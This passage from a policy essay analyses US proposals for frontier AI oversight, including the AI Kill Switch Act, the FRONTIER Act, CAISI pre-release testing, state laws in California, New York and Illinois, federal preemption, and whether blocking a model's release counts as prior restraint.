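Other members of Congress have proposed different ways to stop or test a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

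Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models, including for loss of control. Hawley said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this informally and wanted "to put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate negotiators were also working on the draft that Stan reported in September, which would create both a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies.

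In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to approve or block them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the rule would work only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. A president who wanted to end the review could therefore do so without changing the statute, by letting CAISI fall behind on its tests.

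Writing CAISI itself into law would have the same limitation. On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but it could not make the center's leaders test anything thoroughly.

### The president's veto

None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for comments on their outline. Bills that have not been enacted lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January 2027, under Democratic majorities.

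Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that only a light-touch bill could survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so it would need many Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founders of a new House group on AI safety. That number is notable given the White House's position, but far smaller than an override would require.

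Supporters could attach their bill to one the president needs, such as the annual defence act. Even this might not work, since Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020, though Congress overrode him. Trump might also sign a bill that he could present as his own. He signed Order 14409 twelve days after cancelling the first version. Much of his objection to regulation is that it causes delay, and the FRONTIER Act would impose delay only in an emergency.

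The obstacles to passing a law also protect it from repeal, as do the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, so companies will fight hard over the details before a bill passes.

### State laws as a second safeguard

If the federal government gives up oversight, some of it will continue under state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to update their published safety frameworks every year and to summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that they must also tell the state about serious incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Trump had abolished the federal reporting duty eight months before Newsom signed the law, so California restored part of that reporting and made some of it public.

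New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws mainly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws would not replace federal review before release, because disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

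The state laws also share a gap with the FRONTIER Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft largely took its definition of a frontier model, including the 10^26 threshold, from those laws. A model that falls below the federal threshold will therefore usually fall below the states' thresholds too.

Congress has already tried to stop states from making such rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate tied a version of the ban to broadband grants, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

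On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress. He signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. The order also told agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from the states concerned. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) explains that a president generally cannot override state law in this way, and that the order did not claim to do so.

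Bullock also thought the lawsuits would probably fail. The government's main argument was that state AI laws burden trade between states. But in a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that such laws are generally valid unless they deliberately favour local businesses, which the frontier AI laws do not. He considered the threat to funding more serious because it could affect more than $21 billion in broadband grants. He expected the threat to work better on small Republican states than on California or New York, which could afford to lose the money.

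The results so far are roughly what he expected. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order, Illinois passed its law the following year, and all three frontier laws were on the books in October 2026. But in Florida, the Republican speaker blocked DeSantis's bill. The order was only one of several pressures there. The administration had also lobbied against the bill, and some Florida Republicans disliked regulation anyway.

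### What Congress would trade away

State laws do well on Patashnik's second test because no president can revoke them, and California, New York and Illinois would each have to repeal their own. But Congress could override all of them with a single act, and the FRONTIER Act would do much of that. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reports. The sponsors' July summary names the three states' laws as the target. Roll Call reported in September that the ban would last three years, although the summary gives no end date.

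Supporters think this tradeoff is worthwhile. Leicht, quoted by Transformer, argues that the bill would start building the federal machinery that serious oversight needs, and that waiting for a better bill would waste time. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The July version addressed one complaint about the June draft by protecting state laws on children's safety.

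A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that federal oversight collapses within ten years and, independently, a 20% chance that the state laws do. The chance of losing both is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$$

If a federal statute halves the first risk but overrides the states, the chance of having no oversight at all rises to 25%. The trade could still be worthwhile, because licensed verifiers would do far more than current state laws require. But supporters should defend it on those grounds, not as the safer way to make oversight last. If the override ended after three years, states could regulate again, and Congress would have a reason to revisit the law before then.

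Judged by Patashnik's tests, the main instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Who would lose if it ended | What it takes to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 14409 and its framework | The NSA and early users; few others | A president's signature, or officials who stop asking |
| September accord | Auditors that companies hire | Companies that stop complying |
| CAISI in statute | Its staff and the agencies that use its tests | An act of Congress, or neglect |
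| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | An act of Congress, or a Secretary who lets the office go idle |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside checkers | An act of Congress; state laws would remain |
| State laws | State offices; auditors in Illinois | Three state repeals, or one act of Congress |

### When a lasting power is a danger

Some critics worry that oversight will last too long. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, welcomed the voluntary June order but warned that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he suggests that a later government could use the review to pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into illegal surveillance.

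Stout's precedent comes from the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decode private messages. Companies largely rejected the chip, but the export rules hampered American software for years before the government relaxed them. Stout also doubted that any single model brings a sudden jump in danger. The British tests later in 2026 count against this view, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved a network that GPT-6 Astra solved on every completed run.

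The worry about content has some basis. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" directing agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That order covered only government purchases, but a president who could also delay a company's next model would have much more influence over the model's answers about politics, possibly without ever putting a demand in writing.

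The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of misuse better than current practice. Congress would receive every emergency order. The bill's definition of catastrophe covers deaths, injuries and property damage but not offensive or false opinions, and it excludes risks from information people can already find elsewhere. A determined Secretary might still interpret "imminent" too broadly, and a company might comply before a court had ruled.

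A durable law can also preserve a bad test. The bill sensibly provides for verifiers to lose their licences if new technology makes their methods obsolete, but only Congress could lower the bill's computing threshold. Sponsors could fix this by letting regulators move the threshold in either direction, or by adding a trigger based on what a model can do.

### Is holding back a model censorship?

A language model mostly produces text, and its users have a right to read what others write. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone hears it. On this view, requiring permission to release a model is like requiring permission to publish a book, and secret criteria make the requirement worse because nobody can check whether officials are punishing a point of view.

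There is some legal support for the argument that requiring a licence to publish software violates free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rule that he needed an export licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. In 2001 another appeals court, in a case about software for copying DVDs, agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government more freedom to regulate what the code does.

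That distinction makes a review of hacking ability easier to defend, since counting the networks a model can break into measures what it does, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Model weights are also harder to treat as speech than Bernstein's software, because no person wrote them to communicate an idea and nobody can read them. A review of how well a model persuades voters would be much harder to defend.

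If a court did treat a release as speech, the review's procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-licensing system, holding that a censor must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly, and either approve the film or go to court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders put the burden of proof on the government and have firm time limits, but the company has to start the appeal. A compulsory review before every release, of the kind Amodei wants, would be more vulnerable to this challenge than an emergency power, because it would also delay models that nobody had found dangerous. Sponsors who want such a review to survive in court have good reason to confine it to physical and digital harm and to require the government to ask a judge for any longer delay.
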